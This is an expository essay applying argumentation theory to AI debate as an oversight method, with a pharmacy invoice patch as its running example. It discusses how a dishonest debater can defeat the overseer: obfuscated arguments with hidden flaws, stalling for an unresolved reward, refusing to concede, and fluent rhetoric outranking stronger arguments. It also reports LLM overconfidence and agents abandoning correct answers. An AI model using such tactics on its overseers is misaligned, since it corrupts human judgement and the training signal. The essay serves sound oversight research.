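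At move 6, software can easily run the two programs and compare the totals. This is also safer than trusting either debater's arithmetic, since many programs store decimal fractions inexactly and may round 0.335 down. Move 5 is harder to check. If Alice says instead that nobody can pay a fraction of a cent, her sentence shares hardly any words with the entry about decimals, so to reject the move, the software has to recognise that she is denying something she has accepted.

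### PERSUASIO

PERSUASIO, the platform in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, uses a language model to label every sentence as a type of move and to decide whether two differently worded commitments are equivalent. The platform implements a formal persuasion dialogue that Henry Prakken, a researcher on computational argument, published in 2006. The dialogue has six types of move: making a claim, asking why, giving reasons, conceding, retracting and asking a question. A speaker responding to a claim may ask why, question it, concede it or make the opposite claim, so both sides can argue for a position. A speaker who is asked why can give reasons or retract. The dialogue ends when someone concedes the opponent's original claim or retracts their own.

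The experiment consisted of 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The debaters were thirteen computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model appeared on its own, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up material in a database. The researchers ranked the 22 debaters by their results under the formal rules. For a second ranking, they showed people pairs of short excerpts and asked which speaker was more persuasive, collecting 9,702 judgements.

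The rankings differed considerably. The nine AI systems took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness, but under the formal rules a student came first and five students were in the top ten. The student whom readers found least persuasive ranked tenth under the formal rules, while GPT-4o with the team of agents and the database dropped from first place to thirteenth.

The researchers describe this as a gap between rhetorical fluency and argumentative strength. The fluency is well supported, but the formal ranking is a poor measure of strength. No independent judge determined who had won. Each AI debater decided for itself whether it had conceded or retracted its claim, and debates without a winner after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person took part, counted as draws. A debater with bad arguments could therefore do well by never giving in, which is the opposite of what pragma-dialectics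 requires.

PERSUASIO shows that people and language models can debate in ordinary sentences while software tracks their moves and commitments. To use this for oversight, a developer would need at least a separate judge to decide when a defence has failed, and questions with known answers to check whether that judge is right.

### Claims, grounds and stances

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, impose a lighter structure. They studied systems in which three AI agents discuss a medical question and vote on the answer. Agreement can be misleading. In one example, all three agents correctly recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works.

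The Grounded Debate Protocol is a set of instructions in the prompt. Each agent must state a claim that could be shown false and name a ground for it, such as a medical fact or guideline. In the debate round, it must also take a stance on a specific claim by another agent: agree, disagree or extend. An agent that disagrees must name its own ground. An agent may change its answer only if it has seen a better ground or found a factual error in its own reasoning. A program extracts the labelled fields afterwards for analysis, but nothing stops an agent from ignoring the instructions.

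Wang and Yang measured whether agents who chose the same answer also gave similar reasons. They split each explanation into steps and used language-processing models to score how similar the steps were and whether they contradicted each other. They ran the tests with Qwen 2.5 on about 500 questions from each of two medical collections, and with Llama 3.3 on 100 questions from one of them. The protocol raised the alignment score by 1.43 to 1.99 standard deviations compared with ordinary debate, a very large effect.

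Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with Qwen and by 6 points with Llama, though neither drop was statistically significant. Wang and Yang stress that they measured the similarity of the agents' reasoning, not its correctness. Similar reasoning may even be a drawback for an overseer, since agents that reason alike are less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

A smaller result is more encouraging. For each method, Wang and Yang examined the 100 cases where agents reached the right answer with the least similar reasoning. Contradictory premises were the main problem in 3 cases under ordinary debate and 27 under the Grounded Debate Protocol. Wang and Yang suggest that the labelled format exposes contradictions that vaguer text would hide. If so, an overseer who can't judge the medicine could at least see that two agents rely on incompatible facts, and ask about them.

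PERSUASIO regulates replies and commitments but cannot reliably decide whether an argument succeeds. Wang and Yang's Grounded Debate Protocol requires agents to state which claim they are answering and on what ground, but the agents keep no commitment store and don't have to answer challenges. A system for the invoices would need both sets of rules, along with external checks such as running the two programs.

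### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the invoice discussion, Bob could name an order that the patch got wrong. But sometimes a debater knows that a conclusion is false and cannot find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*. They came across it in 2020 while testing debate with human debaters and judges.

Their simplest illustration concerns prime numbers. Quick tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors, which can take vastly longer. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is not. She picks a point in the middle and says that there is no factor below it and none above it. Bob has run a quick test and knows that she is wrong, but he would have to find a factor to say which half contains one. If he guesses, Alice splits that half again. Bob can't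 reliably tell which half is wrong, as a competent Bob always could in the earlier method of counting primes by repeated halving.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat a debate, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by physics questions, where they could construct similar arguments for every problem they had been studying. A debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected many plausible false claims to build on, without needing to know which claims are false.

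An honest critic of an obfuscated argument can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other does not, and almost every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. If the judge requires critics to point to the flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but no long argument can succeed if a general suspicion is enough to defeat it.

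Good conduct does not solve this problem. Alice can state each step clearly, answer every challenge, keep to the starting points and never misrepresent Bob, and she may not know where the mistake is. Under the rules for a conclusive defence, Bob then has to withdraw a correct doubt. The language use rule forbids unclear wording, but an argument can be clear in every sentence and still be too long to check.

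Barnes and Christiano had already introduced several rules against bad behaviour. Debaters had to state their claims in a fixed format, which made questions harder to evade. Cross-examining an earlier copy of a debater exposed shifts in meaning, and another rule let debaters challenge misleading implications. These rules helped with the problems they addressed, but obfuscated arguments remained a problem. The difficulty is computational, because Bob would need far more time or skill to find the flaw in such an argument than Alice needed to create it.

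### Two protocols for hidden flaws

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim on which she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach a question simple enough for a human to answer. Alice scores points in proportion to Bob's error, provided she named the right direction.

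Suppose Alice is debating Bob and divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob must pick a part to attack, and nine times out of ten he picks a true one and loses. In the new protocol, he gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, it is probably true, and his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. She gains very little, and Bob's estimates already imply that her original claim is false.

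Software reviewers do something similar when they ask for more tests of a section of code that they suspect but haven't found a bug in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold his own on average against a dishonest Alice without using vastly more computation than she does. The proof requires Alice to divide each claim into a small number of parts, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false answers. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion.

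An honest Alice has to pay a price too. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*,

where a low value of *ρ* means a stable argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.

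The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, which is true for a new patch because the hospital keeps its old program. But if Alice were warning that a program already in use was corrupting patients' records, rejecting her argument would be unsafe because the hospital would keep using that program.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the same notion of stability in a simpler protocol. Bob does not have to estimate anything. As in the earlier example of the scientific papers, he either objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive or picks one of its parts at random to pursue. The probability of picking each part depends on how the parts support the conclusion. If Alice's original claim is false, he reaches a false statement at the bottom with a probability of at least

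1 / *ρᵈ*,

where *d* is the number of times they divide a claim. In the example, with two thirds of the papers on Alice's side, *ρ* is 4. With 99 parts at each of three levels, there are 970,299 statements at the bottom. Bob's chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least 1 in 64, so 191 runs are enough to catch it with 95 per cent probability. Each run needs only one human judgement.

This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. But both protocols treat the human's answer to the final question as correct by definition. A real overseer makes mistakes at that point too, and neither proof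 establishes how many the method can tolerate.

The protocols also don't help much with a claim like Alice's about the invoices. If she divides the valid orders into 1,000 groups and says that the totals agree in every group, a single bad group makes her standpoint false, so *ρ* is 1,000. Bob could then win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive, even if the patch were perfect. Alice could claim instead only that the totals agree in the great majority of groups, which random checks can test, but the pharmacy wants every invoice to be right. To show that every invoice is right, she would need a formal proof that a program can check from beginning to end, while Bob needs only his order with three lines at 0.335 to show that one is wrong.

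## The concluding stage: ending the discussion and reaching a verdict

Alice has withdrawn her only argument, and the two programs have returned different totals for Bob's order, but she still maintains that the patch gives the same total as the old code for every valid order. In the concluding stage, she has to give up this standpoint. Godden (2007), in *Commentary on Krabbe*, compares this stage to signing the paperwork, since the argumentation stage has already produced the result and the parties only have to acknowledge it. But in an oversight dialogue, a debater may refuse to acknowledge the result, and the overseer then needs to know which results are possible and when the discussion is over.

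### What a defence can show

The concluding rule obliges the losing party to withdraw its standpoint or its doubts, and the winner may claim nothing more.

Suppose Alice had relied only on her 10,000 test orders, and Bob had shown that each had a single line. Alice would have to withdraw her standpoint, but Bob could not conclude from this that the patch is faulty. According to *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), van Eemeren and Grootendorst find two mistakes in that move. Bob takes over the role of protagonist without accepting the burden of proof, and he overlooks the possibility of having no view. A court that acquits someone for lack of evidence avoids both mistakes, because it finds only that nobody has proved the person guilty.

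An overseer who made Bob's mistake might throw away a good patch or, worse, dismiss a warning. If Alice could not defend her claim that a program was corrupting patients' records, the overseer would conclude that the records were sound and stop looking for the damage.

The opposite fallacy is to treat a successful defence as proof of truth. The hospital might then delete the old program and stop checking the new one's results, and it would have nothing to fall back on if Alice and Bob had shared a false starting point. Krabbe (2007), in *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage*, points out that a defence in pragma-dialectics is conclusive only relative to one discussion, with its own starting points, tests and antagonist.

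A failed attack can still be evidence. The philosopher Douglas Walton accepts some arguments from ignorance as reasonable, namely those with the further premise that a search would have found the thing if it existed. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst would not call these arguments from ignorance, but *Conceptualizing fallacies* finds that the two approaches mostly reach the same judgement on particular cases. For an overseer, the value of Bob's failure depends on how good he is at finding faults. Suppose one patch in five is faulty. If Bob finds 90 per cent of faults and reports none, the probability of a fault falls from 20 per cent to

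(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

If he finds only 10 per cent of faults, it falls to about 18 per cent, and his silence is worth almost nothing.

### Four verdicts

The fifteen technical rules allow three endings: Alice has to retract, Bob has to retract, or neither does. An overseer also needs to know whether Alice only failed to defend her standpoint or Bob showed it to be false, so there are four verdicts. The scores in the table are one possible way to turn these verdicts into training rewards.

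| Verdict | When the overseer gives it | What follows for a new patch | Alice's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | Bob has had the chance to challenge every premise and link, and Alice has answered all his challenges. | The hospital may install it, with the old program as a backup. | 1 | 0 |
| Not defended | Alice's arguments have failed, but Bob has not shown that her standpoint is false. | The old program stays. Alice may return with a new argument. | 0.25 | 0.75 |
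| Refuted | Bob has shown that the standpoint is false. | The old program stays, and the developers receive Bob's evidence. | 0 | 1 |
| Unresolved | A challenge is still open when time runs out, or no agreed test can settle it. | The old program stays while the overseer looks for further evidence. | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Krabbe's analysis supports the distinction between "not defended" and "refuted". A defence can leave nothing to attack if every premise and link has passed an agreed test. An attack on Alice's arguments can never be final, because she might always think of a better argument. Bob's order, however, contradicts the standpoint itself, and no new argument can make the two totals equal.

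Theorists disagree about whether a reasonable discussion can end unresolved. Krabbe argues that it cannot. Once both parties have finished arguing, every contested point has either been defended successfully or not, so one party must retract. *Reasonable Non-Agreement In Critical Discussions* (2010) contrasts this conclusion with several passages by van Eemeren and Grootendorst, who wrote in 1984 that both parties may keep their positions without being irrational. It also examines an example from a later pragma-dialectical book, in which one friend argues that they both badly need a holiday, the other argues that they have no money for one, and each accepts the other's argument as conclusive. Under the theory's own rules, the friends would then have to swap standpoints, which the paper gives as a reason to doubt that this is a real case of reasonable non-agreement.

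Krabbe's reasoning is sound, but it holds only if both parties have had every opportunity to speak, and an overseer with a deadline cannot guarantee that. An oversight dialogue therefore needs the fourth verdict, even if the ideal discussion does not.

### Forced choices and rewards

Most debate experiments require the judge to choose between two answers. This helps research because it makes accuracy easy to measure and prevents judges from improving their scores by declining difficult questions. In training, however, the verdict also decides which debater gets the reward, so a guess counts as much as a verdict the judge has good reason to give.

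*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that can illustrate the downside. Its AI agents discussed yes-or-no questions about the Japanese Civil Code and then voted. With mid-sized models, unanimous votes were right about 70 per cent of the time. The agents split on about a quarter of the questions, and on those the majority was right only 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The study involved no outside judge and no training, so the following calculation uses its figures only as an example.

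Suppose a judge decides 1,000 debates with the same accuracy, and each verdict rewards the winner. In the 750 clear cases, training rewards the right side 525 times and the wrong side 225 times, a net advantage of 300 for the right side. The 250 doubtful cases add 120 correct rewards and 130 incorrect ones, so training gives out a third more rewards but the net advantage falls to 290. Even if the doubtful verdicts were right half the time on average, chance alone would typically move the net advantage by about 16 in either direction. It would be worse if the judge's guesses favoured the more fluent debater, because training would then reward fluency in the cases where nobody could check the content.

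With the scores in the table, an unresolved case favours neither side. Bob also earns more for a refutation than for exposing a weak argument, so he has a reason to look for an actual order with two totals instead of just asking questions. But a debater who is about to lose can now gain by stalling. If Alice expects Bob to refute her, she can raise her score from 0 to 0.5 by prolonging the discussion until time runs out. Leaving unresolved cases out of training would not remove this incentive, because training would discourage losing but not stalling.

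The overseer could fine a debater for stalling. If the overseer notices stalling with a probability *d* and imposes a fine *f*, Alice can expect 0.5 − *d* × *f* from it, so the fine deters her only when

*f* > 0.5 / *d*.

With a probability of 0.8, the fine has to exceed 0.625, which is more than half the reward for a win.

### Debaters who expect to win

The concluding stage would be simple if debaters recognised when they had lost. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested something close to this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions between ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model that gave it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

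Only one side can win, so accurate estimates of the chance of winning would average 50 per cent across the two sides. The models' estimates averaged 72.9 per cent at the start and 83.3 per cent by the end, after they had read their opponents' objections. In 61.7 per cent of these debates, both sides finished with estimates above 75 per cent. Human college debaters are overconfident too. Their estimates averaged about 65 per cent in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, but varied much more than the models' did.

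High confidence can be reasonable against a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. The models' confidence in winning still rose, from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. When the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, their confidence started at 50 and ended at 57.1. The most effective remedy was prompting each model to consider why its opponent could win. This limited the rise to about 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1 per cent, though confidence remained far too high.

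No model in the study was asked to withdraw a claim, and a model might predict a win before a jury even when it would rate its own argument as weak. The motions had no correct answers, and the AI juries were too inconsistent to establish who had won. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may estimate their chances more accurately.

Even so, the figures are a problem for a stage that relies on withdrawal. If a win scores 1, a debater with the average final estimate would concede only for a reward above 0.83. A reward that high would also tempt debaters with accurate estimates to abandon standpoints they could have defended. It is safer to welcome voluntary withdrawals but not depend on them. When an agreed test has decided the point, software can record the withdrawal automatically, and in other cases the overseer can give the verdict even if the loser objects.

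### When to stop

Longer discussions do not necessarily help. When Nguyen and colleagues extended their legal discussions from one round to five, using a small model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy gradually declined. Discussion itself was still often useful. Agents based on the larger Qwen3-30B answered about 88 per cent of the questions correctly when they had to reach agreement, compared with 81 per cent for a single model.

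One of their transcripts shows how this can happen. The agents were asked whether someone who holds land or a building as security for a debt pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the first round, all three correctly answered yes. In the second, one objected that the article they had been given does not mention an exception for contracts. The other two repeated the objection, and the final answer was no. Nguyen and colleagues blame the instruction to criticise earlier answers, which encourages agents to raise objections even when there are no real ones. They recommend stopping as soon as the agents agree.

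For oversight, that advice needs the condition that Bob has at least one full opportunity to challenge Alice's argument before his agreement can end the discussion. In another transcript, the first agent misread an article and the others agreed at once. Even unanimous votes were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear who may end a discussion when the parties do not agree. As children, Krabbe and his brother did it by stating an opinion and shouting "Bang!", which worked for whoever remembered first. In his more serious proposal, either party may suggest closing and pays a small fine if the other refuses. The discussion also closes when both pass in consecutive turns. Godden objects that a losing party could refuse every suggestion, and would require anyone who refuses to contribute something new. A developer could combine these ideas with the lesson about length:

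1. The discussion stays open until Bob has had a chance to challenge every premise and link, and Alice has had a chance to reply.
2. After that, it ends when both pass in consecutive turns.
3. Either may propose to end it sooner. The other can refuse only by adding a new doubt, new evidence or a request for an agreed test.
4. It ends in any case after a fixed number of turns. Bob may not raise a new objection in the last one, and any challenge still open makes the verdict unresolved.

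The fixed limit is necessary because an AI system can raise new doubts indefinitely. Designers would have to set it by running trials on questions with known answers, since a limit that suits a yes-or-no question about a single article may be far too short for a large program.

Godden also describes a party who has nothing left to say but honestly refuses to close the discussion, suspecting that a better critic would find the flaw. Bob is in this position when Alice's argument is too long to check. The overseer could let him end the discussion with a reservation, which would leave the verdict unresolved. Bob should score no more for a reservation than for a loss, or he would enter one whenever he was losing. Alice would still receive 0.5, so she would score less for an argument that nobody can check than for one that removes Bob's doubts.

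### A narrower claim about the invoices

Bob's order settles the first discussion. Alice withdraws her standpoint, the verdict is "refuted", and the pharmacy keeps the old code. She then proposes a narrower standpoint, that the patch gives the same total as the old code for every valid order in which all prices have two decimals.

This claim needs its own discussion. If Alice could amend her standpoint mid-argument, she could escape every refutation by excluding the order that Bob had just found, and the overseer might never notice that she had lost. Godden asks whether commitments still bind the parties once a discussion is over. Here, definitions from the specification and test results can carry over to the new record, but anything that Alice or Bob merely conceded is open again. The new record also needs an entry stating that there is no tax or discount, which the overseer confirms in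 the specification.

Alice now argues that with two-decimal prices every line is already a whole number of cents, so rounding changes nothing. For three items at 1.35 and two at 0.99, both programs calculate

4.05 + 1.98 = 6.03.

Bob asks whether the programs might store these prices inexactly. Alice replies that the errors are tiny fractions of a cent for any realistic order, so rounding removes them. He then asks about refunds. The parties never agreed how to round half a cent on a refund, but Alice answers that half cents can no longer occur. Bob has no further challenge, and the verdict is "defended".

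The pharmacy still sells some tablets priced in tenths of a cent, so it cannot simply replace the old code. It could use the new program only for orders with two-decimal prices, or ask the developers to make the patch round once at the end. Changing the rounding would produce a different patch, which Alice would have to defend from the beginning.

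## How ordinary people judge clear fallacies

In the invoice discussions, software rejected one of Alice's moves because the move contradicted the record. For most other moves, a person has to notice if something is wrong, and an overseer in a hospital or pharmacy has probably never studied argumentation. Would such a person object to the same moves that the pragma-dialectical rules prohibit?

Most of the evidence comes from Conceptions of Reasonableness, a project that researchers in Amsterdam ran from 1995 to 2008. Van Eemeren and colleagues summarise it in their 2012 article as some 50 small experiments on 24 types of fallacy. In each experiment, people without training in argumentation read short dialogues and rated the last contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

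### The first experiment

*The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) reports the project's first experiment, on personal attacks. The participants were 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils, most aged 16 or 17, and none had heard of an argumentum ad hominem. Each pupil read 48 dialogues in which speaker A gives a standpoint and a reason, and speaker B reacts. In 36 of them, B attacks A instead of addressing the standpoint.

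Each variant of the fallacy had twelve dialogues. In one direct attack, A says that a Ford simply drives better, and B replies that A knows nothing about cars. In one indirect attack, A recommends a company for improving the dikes, and B points out that it belongs to A's father-in-law. In one tu quoque, A criticises B's statistics, and B replies that A's own are no better.

In the other twelve dialogues, B's reaction breaks no rule, though it may be just as personal. For example, when A claims impeccable scientific integrity, B answers that A has already tampered with research results twice. This is a sound reply because A's honesty is the point in dispute.

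The researchers divided the dialogues equally among three contexts. They described the domestic context as informal, like a conversation at breakfast, and the political one as a formal debate in which people try to persuade others. In the scientific context, the speakers wanted to resolve a difference of opinion and get closer to the truth. The researchers did not define "reasonable" for the pupils. They told the pupils that there were no right or wrong answers and that they should assume both speakers were telling the truth, since uncertainty about this had confused people in a trial run.

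On average, the pupils rated reactions with a fallacy 3.75 and reactions without one 5.29. They rated direct attacks lowest, at 2.91, followed by indirect attacks at 3.9 and tu quoque at 4.45. The tu quoque rating is above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the pupils found these reactions slightly reasonable on average.

Participants were stricter about scientific discussions, where all three variants scored below the midpoint. Direct attacks averaged 2.57 there and tu quoque 3.66. Ratings of sound reactions hardly differed between contexts, so participants were not stricter about everything said in a scientific discussion. The experiment only partly supports the idea that a developer could make an overseer stricter by introducing a debate as a scientific discussion. Each context had its own dialogues, so the label alone might have had less effect.

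The researchers explain the mild view of tu quoque by saying that people expect others to act consistently with their words. But if A criticizes B's statistics, B's reply that A's are also poor does not make B's any better. If Bob finds a fault in Alice's patch and she answers that his last patch had the same fault, an untrained overseer might well accept her reply as fair.

### Unreasonable or just rude

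Most of these attacks are also rude, and the rudest variant received the lowest ratings. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002), a review of six studies of that rule, nevertheless gives several reasons to doubt that the pupils were rating manners. Many of the sound reactions contained rude phrases too, such as "Are you out of your mind?" The pupils were stricter in the scientific context than in the political one. Both contexts were formal, so pupils who cared mainly about manners should have been equally strict in both.

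The researchers also repeated a shorter version of the first experiment with 24 pupils, who had to explain 12 of their ratings in writing. The researchers could interpret 170 of the 288 explanations. About 86 per cent of these concerned the quality of the argument, such as its relevance, and 11 per cent politeness.

These answers are good evidence that the pupils were not merely objecting to rudeness, but much weaker evidence that they had anything like the freedom rule in mind. Only 66 of the 288 answers, or 23 per cent, described a broken rule, while 41 per cent were blank or impossible to classify. One typical pupil had "the strong feeling something is wrong" but could not say what. An overseer like this pupil could flag a suspicious move but would not know what to ask Alice for next. A short list of the rules, with an example of each fallacy, might help.

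### Other fallacies

The freedom rule also forbids threats, appeals to pity and declaring a subject taboo. Pupils found threats of violence by far the least reasonable. In one such dialogue, A proposes a site for distributing methadone, and B warns that A may soon need false teeth. Other direct threats came next, then direct personal attacks and taboos. Pupils judged indirect attacks, appeals to pity and tu quoque less harshly.

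The effect sizes measure how sharply the pupils distinguished fallacies from sound moves. Each is the share of the variation in pupils' ratings explained by the presence of a fallacy, after removing differences between generally strict and lenient pupils. In the first experiment, the share was 47 per cent for direct attacks, 21 per cent for indirect attacks and 9 per cent for tu quoque. In the two studies of threats, it was 57 and 29 per cent. In one study of appeals to pity, pupils rated tu quoque as highly as the sound reactions, which was one reason the researchers repeated that study.

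Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2005) studied the argument scheme rule in *Ordinary Language Users' Assessments of Misuse of Argument Schemes*. In their dialogues, A states a standpoint, B asks why, and A gives a reason. The researchers compared each fallacy with a sound argument of a similar kind.

| Fallacy | Example | Mean rating | Sound counterpart | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying a fact because of its unwelcome consequences (ad consequentiam) | The sun is unlikely ever to burn up, because life on earth would then be impossible. | 2.64 | Judging a plan by its consequences | 5.03 |
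| Appeal to what everyone believes (ad populum) | Amsterdam is the most criminal city in the Netherlands, because everybody says so. | 2.77 | Citing a poll or survey | 5.02 |
| Slippery slope | If you drop chewing gum in the street, it will end up too filthy to walk in. | 3.31 | Naming several likely consequences of a plan | 4.97 |
| False analogy | Football should change its rules to attract spectators, because companies change their products to attract customers. | 3.41 | Comparing two similar cases | 5.02 |

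The pupils judged the last two fallacies less severely. Arguing from consequences or from a comparison is often legitimate, and these speakers only do it badly, whereas what everybody says about crime in Amsterdam is no evidence at all. The ratings are only roughly comparable, because each fallacy had its own test. But if overseers judge the same way, they are more likely to miss a false analogy, such as Alice's between the pharmacy and the canteen, than a bare appeal to popularity. The false analogies in the test were also easy cases, since three argumentation scholars had checked them and agreed that all were fallacious.

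The researchers included filler dialogues in which a speaker shifts the burden of proof. Pupils rated these between 2.09 and 2.84 on average, about as low as they rated direct personal attacks. If Alice told Bob to prove that her patch was unsafe, most overseers would probably object without prompting.

### The exception

The only fallacy that pupils in the project failed to distinguish from its sound counterpart was the logical form of ad consequentiam. It resembles the reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something false or absurd. Suppose Alice says that if the patch changed the total for a certain order, the two programs would return different totals for it, but they return the same total. This soundly refutes the claim that the patch changed the total. If she instead says that the patch cannot be faulty because the pharmacy would then have to recall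 a year's invoices, which would be a disaster, her argument is fallacious because it shows only that a fault would be unwelcome.

The low rating for the argument about the sun is compatible with this result, because there the researchers compared the fallacy with arguments about plans. When van Eemeren and colleagues compared its logical form with a real reductio, people seldom recognised the reductio as sound and hardly noticed that the imitation was a fallacy. This could be a problem for oversight, because a reductio is often the quickest way to expose an error in a program or a proof. Bob may give a correct refutation and still fail to convince an overseer who distrusts reductios.

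### The experiments in Spain

The Dutch are used to settling differences by patient discussion, so the researchers wondered whether people elsewhere would judge differently. They had the first experiment repeated twice in Spain, with 47 and 29 participants. Some dialogues needed new content. For example, a dispute about adding an egg to minced meat became one about putting more chorizo in the lentils.

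*The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* reports the same main pattern among Spanish participants. They rated fallacious reactions 3.54 on average and sound ones 4.97, and again rated direct attacks lowest and tu quoque highest. But they were no stricter about fallacies in scientific discussions (3.07) than in domestic ones (3.27), and they were most lenient about those in political debates (4.27).

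Politeness also mattered more in Spain, where it accounted for a third of the interpretable reasons and about half of those about domestic dialogues. The researchers suggest that Spaniards may find it especially offensive to attack a friend or relative. A developer should therefore not expect a scientific setting to make every overseer stricter, and should test the instructions on people from the country where they will be used.

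### What people expect of others

A rule works better in a discussion if people also expect others to accept it. In their 2012 article, van Eemeren and colleagues describe two further experiments on this expectation, again using the three variants of ad hominem.

In one study, 56 pupils aged 16 or 17 rated 24 dialogues for themselves and 24 similar ones as they thought "relevant others", meaning friends or relatives, would. Half began with their own ratings and half with their predictions. In both sets, direct attacks scored lowest, followed by indirect attacks and then tu quoque, which the pupils did not distinguish from sound reactions. There was no statistically significant difference between the sets.

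Van Eemeren and colleagues conclude that ordinary arguers expect others to share their standards. The evidence fits this, but a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The pupils also thought about people close to them rather than an opponent in an argument, and nobody checked whether those people agreed. People may just assume that others think as they do. How they would expect an AI debater to judge is an open question.

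The other experiment asked 59 pupils aged 18 or 19 how far each reaction violated a norm. They rated all three variants, this time including tu quoque, as worse violations than the sound reactions, although the effect size for tu quoque was only 4 per cent. Asking about norms may make people slightly more alert to tu quoque than asking what is reasonable, but the pupils in the two experiments also differed in age.

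Van Eemeren and colleagues infer from these ratings that people want others to be held accountable for unreasonable moves. This goes beyond what they asked participants, since someone can believe that a remark violates a norm and still prefer to let it pass. An experiment to test the inference would have to let participants interrupt the speaker or impose a penalty.

### Limits of the experiments

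The researchers collected the results in the 2009 book *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*. It covers only one rule from each of the four stages of a critical discussion: the freedom rule for the confrontation stage, the obligation to defend for the opening, the argument scheme rule for the argumentation stage and the concluding rule for the last. Zenker (2010), in a review for *Cogency*, notes that the tests of the freedom and obligation-to-defend rules include every violation the theory had distinguished by then. The researchers tested a selection of violations of the argument scheme rule, and only the argument from ignorance for the concluding rule.

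The six untested rules include some that the overseer of the invoice discussion would need most. Alice tried to deny an agreed starting point when she objected that prices have only two decimals. The project did not test whether untrained people find such a denial unreasonable, or how they react to a straw man, a disowned premise or a word that changes its meaning. These fallacies are also harder to test, because readers must compare a move with something said earlier. The project's dialogues have two to four turns, but a debate about a patch could have dozens.

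Most participants were secondary-school pupils, and a typical experiment had about 50. In the first experiment, older pupils on a more academic track judged the fallacies slightly more strictly than the other pupils did, but not the sound reactions. Age or education may therefore make a difference, and overseers will usually be older and more educated than these pupils.

The researchers used plain examples and neutral topics to find out what people think of a fallacy once they notice it. The ratings do not show how well people detect a disguised fallacy, or one that supports their own opinion.

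Participants were also told to assume that both speakers were telling the truth, so they didn't have to check the speakers' claims. B's reply about tampering with research is sound only if the tampering happened. In a debate, Alice could invent a similar accusation against Bob, and the overseer would have to find out whether it was true before judging whether her remark was fair.

*Why Study The Overlap Between “Ought” And “Is” Anyways?* (Zenker, 2010) also raises a statistical problem. Averaging the ratings treats the steps on the scale as equal, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 4 to 5. Nobody knows whether the pupils used the scale that way. Researchers often make this assumption, and it is unlikely to explain differences as large as those for threats and direct attacks. It matters more for tu quoque, whose average is close to the midpoint. Counting how many people rated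 each fallacy below its sound counterpart would avoid the problem.

### Whether the ratings can support the rules

The pupils disapproved of personal attacks, but according to the 2009 book, neither this result nor the opposite one would show whether the freedom rule is right. The researchers test only whether people accept the rules and presuppose their problem validity.

Zenker accepts their account and asks why they collected the ratings at all. If the rules help to resolve disputes, people who understand this have a reason to accept them. It is hard to see why it should matter to the theory whether people who have never read the rules already agree with them. Zenker thinks the ratings are useful mainly for raising new questions, such as why the same fallacy should seem worse in a scientific discussion than at breakfast, which the standard theory does not explain.

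The 2012 article by van Eemeren and colleagues contains a partial answer to Zenker, though it does not mention him. They agree that no data can confirm or refute a model of how people ought to argue, but the model can suggest hypotheses about how people do argue. Strategic manoeuvring, the attempt to win while appearing reasonable, makes sense only if people know roughly what is reasonable, expect others to know it too and hold each other to it. Otherwise they could try to win by any means that worked. The experiments test these three conditions.

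This explains why the ratings interest researchers who study persuasion, but it doesn't give the rules any more authority. Zenker reports, but sets aside, a remark by Lotte van Poppel that is more useful to an overseer. Van Poppel points out that if people rejected the theory's norms, the theory would be less likely to improve their arguments. This may be irrelevant to whether the norms are correct, but a developer needs overseers who will apply them.

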